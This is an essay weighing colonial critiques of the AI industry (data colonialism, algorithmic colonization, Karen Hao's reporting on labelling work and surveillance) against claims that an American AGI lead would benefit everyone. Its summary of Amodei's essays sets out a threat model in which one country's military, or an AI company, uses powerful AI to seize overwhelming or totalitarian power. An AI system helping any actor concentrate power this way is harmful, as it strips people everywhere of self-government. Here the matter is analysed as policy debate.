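# AI colonialism and the claim that an American AGI win benefits everyone

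## The benefit claim and where its colonial critics come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. Many American officials and AI executives want the United States to build it first, alone or leading a group of democracies, and they often say other countries would gain too. A US AGI win means that American companies or the American state reach AGI first and keep the lead. The benefit claim, in its full form, is that such a win would be good for everyone, including non-Americans.

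Some scholars and journalists argue that AI companies, most of the leading ones American, take data, labour and resources from people who have little say. Many of these people live in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Most of these countries are former colonies, and the critics argue that the taking repeats patterns of colonial rule. This family of arguments is usually called AI colonialism. The earlier critics were not writing about a race to AGI, so readers have to infer what their work implies for the benefit claim.

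### Who would gain, according to the proponents

The American government is the bluntest proponent of the claim. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, begins from "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It says victory will bring human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security "for the American people". The rest of the plan's summary gives little support for a generous reading in which the flourishing extends to all of humanity. It presents foreigners as customers, allies or rivals. The Trump administration wants the world to adopt American systems, hardware and standards, plans exports to "Allies and Partners", and means to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. The plan's opening lines, which researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025), state that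 "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and collect the economic and military benefits.

OpenAI goes further. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, an overseas extension of Stargate, its American data-centre project. OpenAI (2025) offered partner governments help with data centres on their own soil, a version of ChatGPT for their citizens, and a national start-up fund financed by both sides. In return, partners would invest in Stargate and thus in "continued US-led AI leadership". The company argued that an American lead should help others because "democratic AI" lets people choose how they use the technology, keeps governments from using it to amass control, and leaves firms free to compete, all of which contributes to "broad distribution of the benefits of AI".

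In a companion document on security, OpenAI listed three guiding principles. The first was to extend the American lead ("Extend and maintain our technology leadership"), the second was a broad coalition to promote American-built AI, and the third was to keep the most advanced infrastructure in America. These aims are in tension with free competition, under which an American company could lose its lead.

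The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the company's data centres around the world as serving "safe, secure, and broadly beneficial AGI", and the partnership programme as rooted in democratic values. "Democratic" evidently describes the American supplier more than the Emirati customer. The phrase "broadly beneficial AGI" comes closer to the full benefit claim than anything in the White House summary.

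In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, considers what would happen if one country's military controlled "powerful AI" and no other country had an equivalent. He describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The other countries could not defend themselves, and he compares the conflict to a war between humans and mice. With AI surveillance and armed drones, a dictator would no longer need obedient humans, and the result could be a worldwide totalitarian state. An early leader may also gain a permanent lead, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Amodei concludes that the leader must not be an authoritarian country, and he regards the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat. Anthropic likewise wrote in 2026, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development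 and deployment."

The premise about mice and humans applies regardless of a country's constitution. To a Bolivian or a Kenyan, an American military with sole control of powerful AI would also be a foreign military they could not defend against. Amodei recognises part of this problem. He ranks democracies that compete in AI as the second most serious threat, mainly because their governments could turn the technology on their own people, and he wants firm limits on how they may use it.

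In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment, defend one another and share AI's economic benefits among themselves. He wrote that coordination "could help bring the benefits of AI to developing countries", for instance through common rules for approving new drugs. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. Until then, the coalition should make it "less and less attractive" to stay outside.

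The proponents also differ on what winning means. The White House wants American technology used everywhere. Amodei scorns people who defend chip sales to China as a way to spread the American "tech stack"; he likens this to arming North Korea with nuclear missiles and boasting that Boeing made the casings. But the administration also wants tighter enforcement of its chip export controls, and both sides agree that Americans and their allies should decide who gets the chips.

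So the promise widens from the American people, to allies and partners, to members of a coalition that everyone might one day join. None of these statements guarantees that a US AGI win would leave everyone better off. Much of the case also rests on comparing American leadership with Chinese leadership. If Amodei is right, a Kenyan should prefer American leadership, but could still end up worse off than today.

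### States, companies and what "colonial" means

Colonialism is rule over another people and the taking of their land, labour and resources for the ruler's gain. An empire is the larger structure, in which one centre of power controls several other societies. It may control them directly, with governors and garrisons, or informally, through debt, trade and threats, while local governments stay in office. Coloniality refers to the hierarchies of race, knowledge and wealth that outlast formal colonial rule.

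No AI company is a coloniser on the strict definition, because none governs a people. States tax, legislate, police and make war, whereas a company's power comes from owning things that other people need. Amodei makes a similar distinction, although he lists AI companies among the actors that might abuse AI to seize power. He says they have the data centres, the models, the expertise and in some cases daily contact with hundreds of millions of users, but lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state".

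The separation between companies and governments has failed before. The English East India Company was a trading firm with shareholders, but it came to govern much of India with its own army and tax collectors until the Crown took over in 1858. Amodei himself cites it as an example of a company growing strong enough to capture a state or act like one, and he doubts that AI can safely be entrusted entirely to either governments or companies.

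In AI the two kinds of power already overlap. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), OpenAI works closely with the US government, which holds export control powers, to decide where its technology can go. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that AI companies "have a responsibility to put America's national security first". By then Anthropic had barred customers in restricted regions such as China, as well as firms anywhere with majority owners based there. A government in Nairobi or La Paz that builds its health service on an American model therefore depends on a company and, indirectly, on Washington. This dependence falls well short of colonial rule, but it could become informal empire if Washington used it to dictate policy.

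### From coloniality to digital colonialism

Most colonial critics of technology rely more on the concept of coloniality than on colonialism in the strict sense. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano introduced the concept, in Spanish, in 1989. Most of Latin America had been independent since the early nineteenth century, yet the ranking of people by race, and of European knowledge above every other kind, still shaped who owned, who laboured and whose learning counted. Couldry and Mejias, two central figures in the field, summarise coloniality in their survey *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021) as long-term global asymmetries in economic, cultural and knowledge production.

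This concept lets a critic call a relationship colonial without identifying a colonial government, but a careless writer can make almost any inequality between rich and poor countries fit it. In 2017 Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies digital labour, warned of a "neocolonialism pitfall", the assumption that every international power relation is a neocolonial one. He added that such talk places formerly colonised countries "outside change and agency", as mere victims. Casilli wanted a more careful version of the approach. His warning applies to the present dispute too, since OpenAI reports that many countries asked it for help with AI infrastructure. A minister who asks for a data centre is making a choice, even if there are few options, and a critic has to explain what is wrong with those options.

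Computer scientists took up these ideas before AI was the main concern. Couldry and Mejias trace the first link to 2010, when Lilly Irani, Paul Dourish and colleagues proposed "postcolonial computing", a way to study how history and power relations shape the design of computer systems. Syed Mustafa Ali, who first presented "decolonial computing" in 2014, asked who does the computing and where.

The phrase "data colonialism" entered the academic debate in 2016, in an article by Jim Thatcher and co-authors that drew on the geographer David Harvey's reworking of an idea from Karl Marx. Marx had used "primitive accumulation" for the seizures of land and labour that preceded industrial capitalism. Harvey argued that such seizures never stopped, and renamed the process "accumulation by dispossession". Thatcher and his co-authors treated the collection of personal data as a further case of it. They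 still explained data collection as a product of capitalism and offered colonialism as a metaphor. Couldry and Mejias object to this because they regard data extraction as a new stage of colonialism in its own right.

In his 2019 article on digital colonialism, Michael Kwet identifies the United States as the empire, with South Africa as his main case. Kwet argues that American companies control the software, hardware and network connections on which other countries run. This control lets them collect rent and data, and gives them power over the "political, economic and cultural domains of life". In his account, American intelligence agencies work with these companies to watch people abroad. Of all the early versions of the colonial critique, this one ties technology most directly to American state power. Kwet was not writing about AGI, but his argument implies that a US AGI win would give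 this empire a layer of technology more powerful than any it now controls.

Couldry and Mejias object that Kwet says little about Chinese technology companies in Africa, although he has since argued that American companies have more power worldwide. They also say his whole account could be redescribed as "global surveillance capitalism", meaning profit from data about people's behaviour, in a neo-colonial setting. That matters to a theorist of data but hardly affects the benefit claim, since American control is just as real under either name. The omission of China weakens Kwet's criticism more, because Amodei defends American leadership by comparing it with Chinese leadership, and a critic who leaves China out has not answered that argument.

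The critique also has adherents inside the industry. "Decolonial AI" (2020), by the Google DeepMind scientist Shakir Mohamed with Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, examines "algorithmic coloniality", the way algorithms reproduce colonial structures of power. It proposes to counter this by reforming how the field pursues fairness, accountability and transparency. This programme is much milder than Kwet's, and a person could accept all of it and still hope that an American laboratory reaches AGI first. In the same year, Sabelo Mhlambi proposed enriching AI governance with Ubuntu, an African view that a person exists through relations with others.

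Most of the colonial critique of AI today comes from three bodies of work. Media and communication scholars Nick Couldry, of the London School of Economics, and Ulises Ali Mejias, of the State University of New York at Oswego, developed data colonialism into a full theory in their 2019 book *The Costs of Connection*. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist from Ethiopia, used the term "algorithmic colonization" in a 2020 paper to describe corporate control of African societies through imported algorithms and digital infrastructure. Karen Hao, an American journalist, wrote a series on AI colonialism in 2022 and a book on OpenAI as an empire in 2025, and she addresses the race for AGI directly.

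In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV used the same vocabulary in an encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching. "Even today, colonialism assumes new forms," he wrote, adding that it "no longer dominates only bodies, but appropriates data". His use of the word shows that the analysis has spread well beyond universities, though it isn't evidence that the analysis is right.

Lushombo (2026), who spoke at the Vatican press conference on the encyclical, singled out this passage and connected it to schooling. Many African and Asian traditions treat learning as something people do together, in dialogue. AI can turn it into a solitary transaction, and a culture that loses its own way of learning is, on this view, easier to exploit. OpenAI offers partner countries better education through a ChatGPT "localized in their language and for their culture". Lushombo's objection would apply even if the translation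 were perfect, because it concerns what happens to a community when its members learn from a machine instead of from one another.

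## Data colonialism and algorithmic colonization

Pope Leo XIV's statement that colonialism now appropriates data is close to what Couldry and Mejias argued in 2019 in *The Costs of Connection*. They were writing about phones, online platforms and warehouses, and treated AI mainly as a tool for processing the data companies collect.

### How life becomes a resource

Data colonialism, in their definition, is "an emerging order for the appropriation of human life" through the continuous extraction of data for profit.

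Data colonialism, as Couldry and Mejias describe it, begins with recording. One of their examples is the novelist Sally Rooney, who had fainting spells because she forgot to drink and turned to an app that reminds people to have some water. Managing thirst, which her body used to do by itself, now depends on a distant infrastructure from which a company can profit. A shopping list becomes data in this sense when someone types it into Google's Keep app instead of writing it on paper, because it has then entered a system built to collect it and earn from it. Social media account for only a small part of this collection. What Couldry and Mejias call the "social quantification sector" includes makers of internet-connected fridges, data brokers and Uber, and the same kind of tracking is found throughout logistics and the rest of business.

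Companies then treat the recordings as free for the taking. Colonial powers treated land this way under the legal doctrine of *terra nullius*, or no one's land, which opened territory to whoever had the means to exploit it. Businesspeople now speak of data as "exhaust" or "the new oil". In January 2019, a day after it was fined for privacy violations, Google compared data to sunlight. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) reject the comparisons to oil and sunlight because data are not found in nature, and companies must first rearrange people's lives to produce them.

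A record of one person's thirst is worth almost nothing, but a company with millions of such records can find patterns in them, sell what it learns and keep the proceeds. Companies profit this way even when people use their platforms to challenge the powerful. After Idle No More, a protest movement of indigenous peoples in Canada, the Nishnaabeg writer Leanne Betasamosake Simpson reflected that every tweet and video the protesters posted had also made money for some of the world's largest corporations.

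Finally, the companies present all this as progress, saying that they are connecting people, personalising services and building communities. Couldry and Mejias see this as the old claim to superior reason. The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in 1950 that European science and map-making had given the conquerors of the Americas a better title to the land than its inhabitants had. According to Couldry and Mejias, enthusiasts for big data make a similar argument, that only those with enormous computing power can properly know the world, and that such people should therefore have access to everyone's data.

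An obvious difficulty with the comparison to colonialism is that copying data does not deprive anyone of it, as taking land does. Couldry and Mejias answer that the real loss is freedom. They argue that people need some inner space that no outside system monitors, and that continuous tracking wears it away until they can hardly call themselves selves. Laura Carter, who reviewed their book for LSE, found this too bleak. She argued that when officials decide on welfare benefits from a collection of data points, they restrict the space a person may occupy in the world, but the person keeps her autonomy. Carter seems right, since a claimant turned down by a scoring system is angry partly because she still knows her own mind.

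### Terms of service and the Requerimiento

The book's best-known comparison concerns consent. In the early sixteenth century, Spanish conquistadors would stop outside a village, sometimes in the middle of the night, and read out a document called the Requerimiento. It demanded that the inhabitants submit to the Church and the Spanish crown, and threatened to make war on them, enslave them and their children, and take their goods if they refused. The conquistadors read it in Spanish, which the villagers did not understand.

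In *Colonized by Data*, a talk at Harvard, Couldry and Mejias (2019) compared this 1513 text with an old version of the terms for Google's Chrome browser. Users granted Google a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide, royalty-free" licence to reproduce, adapt and publish whatever they posted through the service. Hardly anyone reads such terms. In both cases the stronger party writes the text, the weaker party cannot understand it or does not try to, and the stronger party gains a formal justification for what it was going to do anyway.

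The two cases also plainly differ. A villager who refused could expect war, while a person who refuses Chrome can install another browser. Chrome's licence was also non-exclusive, so users could still use their own photographs as they liked, whereas the villagers stood to lose their land and liberty. Couldry and Mejias concede the difference in force, arguing that the first colonisers had no prior relationship with the people they robbed and could use only violence or deception, while companies today can rely on habits formed over two centuries of capitalism. The comparison illustrates sham consent well, but it doesn't establish that anything colonial is going on, because a tenant who signs a forty-page lease without reading it is in much the same position.

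Yet the two insist that they are not using a metaphor. They grant that the methods, scale and intensity have changed, and they deny any equivalence with slavery, but they say the function is still to dispossess. They also argue that the beginning of the new colonialism should be compared with the beginning of the old, not with its state five centuries later. On their account, the old colonialism was at its core a grab for resources, and violence and racism were tools for enforcing it.

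Data collection may literally be a case of colonialism if, as that definition implies, colonialism is essentially appropriation on a vast scale, but not if it also requires rule over another people, as the word ordinarily does. The communication scholars Segura and Waisbord objected in 2019 that without brutal physical violence the methods cannot be called colonialist, and that "data extractivism" would be a better name. Couldry and Mejias replied that colonisers themselves replaced force with law and science as their relations with the colonised developed, so the absence of force shows only that there is more than one way to dispossess people. That is true of the later colonies, but law and science arrived there after the soldiers, and the colonised knew that the soldiers could return.

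### Surveillance capitalism, America and China

The main rival account is Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which describes how companies record people's behaviour to predict and influence it. Zuboff also mentions colonial conquest, but Couldry and Mejias think she treats it only as a striking parallel. They read her as describing a recent, deviant form of American capitalism that reformers could rein in. In *Colonising ourselves*, a 2020 interview, Couldry told van der Spuy that critics of this kind tend to assume that "the rest of capitalism is fine". He thinks the problem extends throughout capitalism. Employers track warehouse workers minute by minute, and ordinary firms now run on data about their own operations, so reforming Facebook would change little.

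They also consider a longer timescale. The plunder of the Americas helped to pay for industrial capitalism, which took some two centuries to emerge, and today's seizure of data may be preparing an economic order that nobody can yet describe. This is why they want to challenge data collection itself, whereas most privacy law regulates what companies do with the data afterwards.

Neither side wrote about the claim that an American AGI win benefits everyone, but the choice between these accounts affects it. Zuboff's view, as they report it, implies that an American lead could become acceptable if Congress passed good laws. Their own view implies that, even with those laws, the lead would still rest on taking from people everywhere, including Americans.

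Couldry and Mejias give China a full part in their theory, so the complaint they made against Kwet doesn't apply to them. They count Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the colonising companies, and they describe data colonialism as having two poles, China and the West, with India in between. In the Harvard talk, one of them said he was not fool enough to be optimistic about how that competition would end. The theory gives no reason to hope for a Chinese victory and little reason to fear one more than an American victory, so it doesn't answer Amodei's comparison of the two. A reader could accept all of *The Costs of Connection* and still prefer that the data be held in a country with independent courts.

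### The user with a pension

Has anyone colonised a retired teacher in Ohio who enjoys her phone, uses it to find her way and watch films, and draws a pension from a fund that holds shares in Google's parent company?

Couldry and Mejias have to say yes. Human life is everywhere, so the extraction can happen anywhere, and they speak of an "internal" colonialism within the colonising societies. Her enjoyment doesn't count against this. One of them told the Harvard audience that he had used an app to get there by bus, and was happy with it as long as it gathered nothing else about him. The pension probably wouldn't change their answer either. They oppose proposals to pay people for their data because payment risks making the collection look legitimate, and a dividend is open to the same objection.

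The answer is consistent, but it stretches the concept a long way. The teacher likes the service, receives a little of the profit and can vote for the legislators who regulate the company. Colonial subjects generally had none of these advantages. One can say that companies watch her too closely and she has little choice about it, without calling her colonised.

Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, focuses on users who also benefit from the big technology companies in his 2026 critique *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter. He points out that more than half of Americans have a stake in these companies through shares, pensions or funds. He proposes calling such users "digital creoles" because they are both exploited and beneficiaries. The pleasures of using the technology are also real, and he thinks critics who dismiss them as a myth of convenience cannot explain why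 people keep coming back.

His next objection is that people under direct colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas most users need a third party to tell them that a company is harvesting their data. This weakens the comparison between the experiences of users and colonial subjects. It has less force against the charge that companies take from users, since a person can be robbed without knowing it.

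Slobodian also thinks the critics picture empire as films do, with legions and a central command. Real empires ruled cheaply, through local authorities and compradors, the native merchants and middlemen who supplied what the colonisers wanted and profited from it. He says Couldry and Mejias mention go-betweens, but as people who served early on out of fear, when the whole system depended on them. This corrects the colonial analogy and arguably improves it, since the corrected version fits a Gulf monarchy that hosts an American data centre far better than a picture of plunderers and victims does.

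In the end, though, he prefers to frame the problem as capitalism. He argues that transnational companies were pushing poorer countries around long before the internet, and that calling them an "empire" adds outrage but little analysis. In his view, workers who organise against a platform need the language of strikes, and governments need the capacity to exercise the sovereignty they already formally hold. He cites Brazil's moves to keep data and data centres in the country. The "Bandung" of his title refers to the 1955 conference at which Asian and African states looked for a course independent of the Cold War powers.

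Couldry and Mejias (2026) answered Slobodian on 1 December in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*. They agree that capitalism still orders the world, and say they aim to trace how colonialism led to capitalism's present stage. They now reduce colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets across the globe for the benefit of an elite, and a mindset that justifies the seizure. Their new examples come from AI companies, which treat almost everything that artists, musicians and writers make as "fair game" for training language models, and whose data centres take up land and natural resources on a large scale. They also distinguish colonialism from empire, which they associate with political structures. This weakens Slobodian's remark that nobody lives in a literal empire, although their own book called the outcome of data colonialism the "Cloud Empire".

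The point about training is a good one, because someone who uses a free app at least gets the app, whereas a company may train a model on a novelist's books without asking her or giving her anything. But the two principles also fit a great deal of ordinary capitalism. English landlords who enclosed the common fields of English villages seized assets for an elite and justified it with a theory of improvement. So Slobodian's doubt about what the colonial label adds is still fair.

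The colonial comparison would add something if the losses followed the old colonial lines. Couldry and Mejias expect this. In a passage Slobodian quotes, they write that the new colonialism will lie over "the 500-year-old map of historical colonialism". The retired teacher would then look like an exception. A user in Nairobi may enjoy the same apps, but is less likely to have the pension and has no vote in American elections. If the returns from AGI go largely to holders of American shares, a US AGI win would widen that gap. This is an inference from Slobodian's argument, which he limits to the Global North.

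### Algorithmic colonization in Africa

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) tries to supply evidence from poorer countries. She argues that imported AI carries the values of the societies that made it, fits African needs badly, crowds out local products, and sends the profits abroad. From this she concludes that technology companies now hold the kind of control that colonial states exercised by force, though she allows that the line between companies and states is "fuzzy".

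Facebook's population map illustrates the premise about values. In 2016 the company announced that it was mapping the population density of most of Africa using satellite images, population data and computer vision. It spoke of humanitarian aid and connecting the unconnected. To Birhane, this sounded like the old colonial claim to know what these people need. She borrows from Zuboff the idea of conquest by declaration, in which the conqueror finds a legal justification, announces a claim, and then builds the institutions that turn the claim into fact. On this reading, Facebook made itself the authority on where Africans live.

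The map clearly involves AI, unlike some of Birhane's other examples, but it is less clear that it caused harm. Birhane doesn't name anyone it harmed, and a health ministry might find it useful for planning a vaccination campaign. She objects to who gets to decide, and that objection would stand even if the map were accurate and useful.

She supports the premise about fit with an example from medicine. In a 2019 comparison of early detection methods for breast cancer, Black and Richmond found that mammography, though successful in rich countries, is not an effective way to reduce deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients there are younger on average and tend to arrive with advanced disease, and treatment is scarce. Self-examination and examination by a clinician serve them better. A mammogram is an X-ray, and nothing in the example depends on an algorithm, so the study does not show whether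 imported AI fails. But since even a well-tested medical technology can work poorly in a new setting, hospitals should test imported AI on their own patients before they rely on it.

The evidence for crowding out is weaker. Birhane quotes a claim from a Knowledge Commons Brasil web page that Nigeria imported 90% of its software, leaving local programmers to write add-ons for foreign packages. The figure dates from 2019 or earlier and covers all kinds of software. It shows that Nigeria depended on imports, but not that imports kept a local industry from growing. Economists have long debated the same question about textiles and steel. Answering it for Nigeria would require knowing what Nigerians would have built without the imports, and cheap foreign software may have helped as many local firms as it hurt.

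Birhane's fullest example is digital lending in Kenya. According to figures she cites from the researcher Nicholas Loubere, the British company Vodafone held 40% of the Kenyan mobile operator Safaricom, the Kenyan state held 35%, and other investors, mainly wealthy foreigners, held 25%. Safaricom reported a profit of $620 million in 2019, which went into dividends. Birhane concludes that rich people abroad were profiting from some of the world's poorest communities.

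Based on those numbers, if the company paid out the whole sum in proportion to shares, Vodafone received about $248 million and the Kenyan state about $217 million. Most of the money may well have left the country, but more than a third went to the Kenyan treasury. The figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how much came from lending or from AI.

Birhane's underlying objection, which she shares with the economist Milford Bateman, is that microcredit keeps poor borrowers permanently in debt, although these small loans are sold as a way out of poverty. The objection would apply equally if people approved the loans by hand. AI's role is in apps such as Branch and Tala, both run from California, and in the practice of judging creditworthiness from browsing history, likes and location. Borrowers have to expose much of their private lives to get a small loan, a harm that older lenders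 could not have inflicted. Software also makes it cheap to lend to people no bank would have bothered to assess, so if Bateman is right about the loans, it harms more people.

Kenya's national biometric identity scheme is similarly mixed. To enrol, people needed papers such as a birth certificate, which members of some ethnic and religious minorities had long found hard to obtain. Without enrolment they risked being shut out of jobs, business registration and travel. The discrimination predated the scheme, but exclusion is harder to get around when every service depends on the same digital system. In January 2020 Kenya's High Court delayed the programme.

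The examples give good reason for suspicion about who controls imported systems, but they include little measurement of the damage AI itself had done by 2020. Birhane might fairly reply that nobody had been funding such measurements. At a large technology conference in Tangier in 2019, she found ministers, diplomats and companies rushing to get Africa "teched-up", while hardly anyone listened to the few people who raised possible harms.

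### How Western is it?

Birhane objects to a business model through which a few monopolies impose their values and stifle alternatives. She says she does not reject AI in general, or even AI "originally developed in the West". She praises a machine-learning model that the Kenyan researcher Wayua and her team built to detect early disease in cassava plants, and she thinks good data could expose inequalities between men and women in Ethiopia. In her paper's abstract, she more bluntly calls Western-developed AI "unfit for African problems". Her qualified position is the better one to debate, and it leaves open that a US AGI win could benefit Africans, provided they could adapt the technology and refuse the parts they did not want.

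She also argues that many of the principles of AI ethics are utilitarian and aim at the best outcome for the greatest number, so they never put minorities at the centre. This criticism of utilitarianism is too quick, since a utilitarian can give priority to a small group whose suffering is severe. But her worry also applies to the claim that a US AGI win would benefit everyone, because such a win might raise the world's total welfare a great deal and still leave a Kenyan minority worse off.

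The label "Western" is the weakest part of the paper. It fits Branch and Tala, but only partly fits Safaricom, whose second-largest shareholder, by Birhane's figures, was the Kenyan government. It doesn't fit Harare, because the 2018 news report she cites is about Zimbabwe's government getting facial recognition technology from China. She is concerned that such cameras may misidentify people who were under-represented in the training data and that they help to build a surveillance state. Both concerns apply whoever makes the cameras. In each of these countries, Africans also bought, licensed or part-owned the systems, much like Slobodian's compradors, and some may have wanted the surveillance.

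"Foreign and unaccountable" would describe these cases better than "Western". An American victory might change where Harare buys its cameras. If American law barred American companies from selling to abusive police forces, people in Zimbabwe could be somewhat safer. But their protection would depend on legislators in Washington, whom they cannot vote out.

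## Karen Hao's AI colonialism and empires of AI

Birhane had few measurements of harm to draw on. Karen Hao, who has an engineering degree from MIT, went to find the people affected. She had read *The Costs of Connection* on her honeymoon in Spain. Her series ran in four parts in 2022, and she worked with local reporters on some of them.

In her introduction, MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, Hao says where the parallel stops. AI companies do not seize land as the conquistadors did or run on mass slavery, and she thinks it would diminish past traumas to say that they are repeating that violence. In her view, the drive for profit does carry over, making companies want ever more users and data, and so does the assumption that workers in poor countries can do without a decent wage. She was less careful about land in a later interview with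 the AI Now Institute, before India's 2026 AI summit, when she listed it among the things Silicon Valley takes from most of the world. Data centres do need land, but companies usually buy or lease it.

### The 2022 series

The series opens with the Pulitzer Center's *South Africa's Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (2022), in which Hao and Heidi Swart describe Vumacam, a company that rents private security firms the footage from more than 6,600 cameras, over 5,000 of them in Johannesburg. Software learns what is normal for each camera from 100 hours of footage and flags anything unusual. In one control room, it had flagged a man for running and a woman for standing in a hall and texting, and the operator dismissed both alerts. Number-plate recognition has more serious consequences, because a security firm can add any plate to its private watch list without anyone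 checking its reasons, and guards may then stop the car.

The people who can pay for this protection are mostly white, while the cameras also watch mostly Black people who have no say in the matter. Kwet, the theorist of digital colonialism, compares the cameras to the passbooks that apartheid governments used to control where Black people could go. Vumacam calls such claims misleading and says it does not use facial recognition. It credits its cameras with helping in 85 arrests in one business district over seven months, but did not know how many led to convictions. The demand for protection is real, since South Africa had more than four times the homicide rate of the United States.

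The story documents a racial hierarchy that outlasted the government that enforced it, which is close to what Quijano meant by coloniality. It is a weaker example of foreign domination. Vumacam is South African, its cameras came from Chinese and Swedish companies, and its video-management software was Danish. *Surveillance in South Africa* nonetheless argues that American involvement has grown in every era. It says that American corporations supplied computer technology essential to apartheid government, and that the United States now has "unprecedented control over South African affairs". Vumacam's suppliers do little to support that last claim. When Johannesburg's roads agency refused Vumacam further permits, saying the company would spy on the public, Vumacam sued and won. The judge left open the privacy question, which South African legislators could have settled but had not.

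The link to Silicon Valley is much clearer in Venezuela. Companies that train AI need people to label data, such as every pedestrian and road marking in a video for a self-driving car. Demand for this work grew rapidly around 2017, as Venezuela's economy was collapsing. By mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two labelling platforms, where they made up three-quarters of the workforce.

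In *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández profile Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, who studied for a career in oil but ended up labelling data for a platform called Appen, first in Venezuela and then in Colombia. In good times she averaged $70 a week. Later, as more workers competed for fewer tasks, she made only $6 to $8 some weeks, less than the $10 minimum for a withdrawal. She slept with an alarm set to ring whenever a task appeared.

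Scale AI, an American company whose clients included OpenAI, drew Venezuelans into a programme that promised training and minimum hourly wages. It sharply cut their bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the programme in April. Hernández tried Scale's ordinary platform and earned 11 cents in two hours. Scale said Venezuelans earned a little over 90 cents an hour on average, and that it was committed to fair wages everywhere.

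No AI company caused Venezuela's collapse, and Fuentes said she had survived because of Appen. It would be hard to argue that she would be better off if the platform had never existed, but the work could still be unfair. The platforms set the rates, suspended accounts and could always recruit elsewhere, so workers had little power to improve their terms, which supports a charge of exploitation. Hao calls it colonial because poor countries supply the labour and rich ones collect the profit, which is also true of much of the clothing trade.

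The last two parts are about resistance and alternatives. *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022) describes motorcycle-taxi drivers in Jakarta who get their orders through the Gojek app. One of them, Kejo, could earn up to $56 a day until 2016, but by 2022 he made $21 at most. The drivers pooled what they knew about the algorithm at roadside "base camps", where they had long gathered. Kejo rejected food deliveries for a week until the app sent him passengers instead. Others used unauthorised apps to fake their location.

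Drivers also won formal concessions. Gojek began charging customers for parking at some malls and offices, and the transport ministry recognised motorcycle taxis after a threatened strike before the 2018 Asian Games. Gojek is Indonesian, so "colonial" can only describe how it manages people. The drivers' gains look fragile. According to The Jakarta Post's *Platform workers need more than algorithmic transparency* (2026), one platform in Indonesia now sells subscriptions that give drivers priority for orders, leaving fewer for drivers who don't subscribe.

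The series ends in Kaitaia, a poor town in the far north of New Zealand, where Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona run a Māori radio station, Te Hiku Media. As Hao recounts in *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), they wanted to transcribe interviews with elderly native speakers, but few people knew the language well enough. So they asked people to read prepared sentences aloud, which gave them recordings already matched to text. They offered a $5,000 prize to the group that recorded the most, and in ten days about 2,500 people supplied 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku used these recordings to adapt an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation, and the first version recognised Māori speech with 86% accuracy.

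Contributors still owned their recordings. Te Hiku also wrote a licence that lets outsiders use the data only if they respect Māori values and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. When Hao wrote, no other organisation had used the licence, and it was unclear whether Te Hiku could enforce it.

### What makes a company an empire

*Empire of AI* (2025) draws on about 300 interviews with around 260 people, about 90 of whom work or have worked at OpenAI. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, would not speak to Hao. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that she had set out to write about the AI industry as a new form of empire and chose to organize the story around OpenAI.

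In *Why AI Companies Are 'Modern-Day Empires'*, Hao told Kuo that empires share five features. They take resources that are not theirs, as AI companies take the data of billions of people. They exploit labour. They control knowledge, and AI companies now conduct or fund much of the research that might expose their failings. They claim to be the good empire that must beat an evil one, which AI companies often identify as China. They also claim a civilising mission to bring modernity to everyone.

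None of the five features involves governing people, and a large twentieth-century oil company could have had the first three. Slobodian's complaint that the word adds outrage but little analysis is therefore partly justified here.

The civilising mission bears most directly on the claim that an American AGI win benefits everyone, because colonial governments also justified their rule by the good it would do the people they ruled. That is a reason to distrust the promise, but it does not make the promise false. If AGI led to a cure for malaria, millions of Africans would be better off, even if its makers had justified their work the way colonial governments justified their rule.

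### Two dollars an hour in Nairobi

OpenAI hired Sama, an American outsourcing company with workers in Kenya, to label examples for a filter that would keep abusive text out of its products. The workers read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, some taken from the internet and some that OpenAI had prompted its own models to write. They had to decide what kind of abuse each passage contained and whether it involved children. Mophat Okinyi, who worked on the sexual content team, at one point had a quota of 15,000 items a month. He said in TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* that the work brought on insomnia, depression and panic attacks, and his wife left him after seeing him change.

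Accounts of the pay differ. Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT's AI content filters devastated workers' mental health* summarises a TIME investigation that put take-home pay between $1.32 and $2 an hour. CMSWire's *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* reports that Okinyi's team leader, Mathenge, said it was about $1, while OpenAI believed it was paying $12.50 an hour for each worker. Even a worker on $2 received 16 cents of each dollar OpenAI thought it was spending. Offices, managers and taxes must account for part of the rest. OpenAI said it had chosen Sama partly for its commitment to good practice, but Okinyi and Mathenge found the counselling inadequate.

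Hao sees only ideology behind a system that pays researchers millions and Okinyi $2 an hour. The pay gap also has an ordinary economic cause, since few people can do the research and many Kenyans needed work. This does not excuse the psychological harm. A panic attack is as bad in Nairobi as in San Francisco, and a company that paid researchers millions could have paid for proper psychological care.

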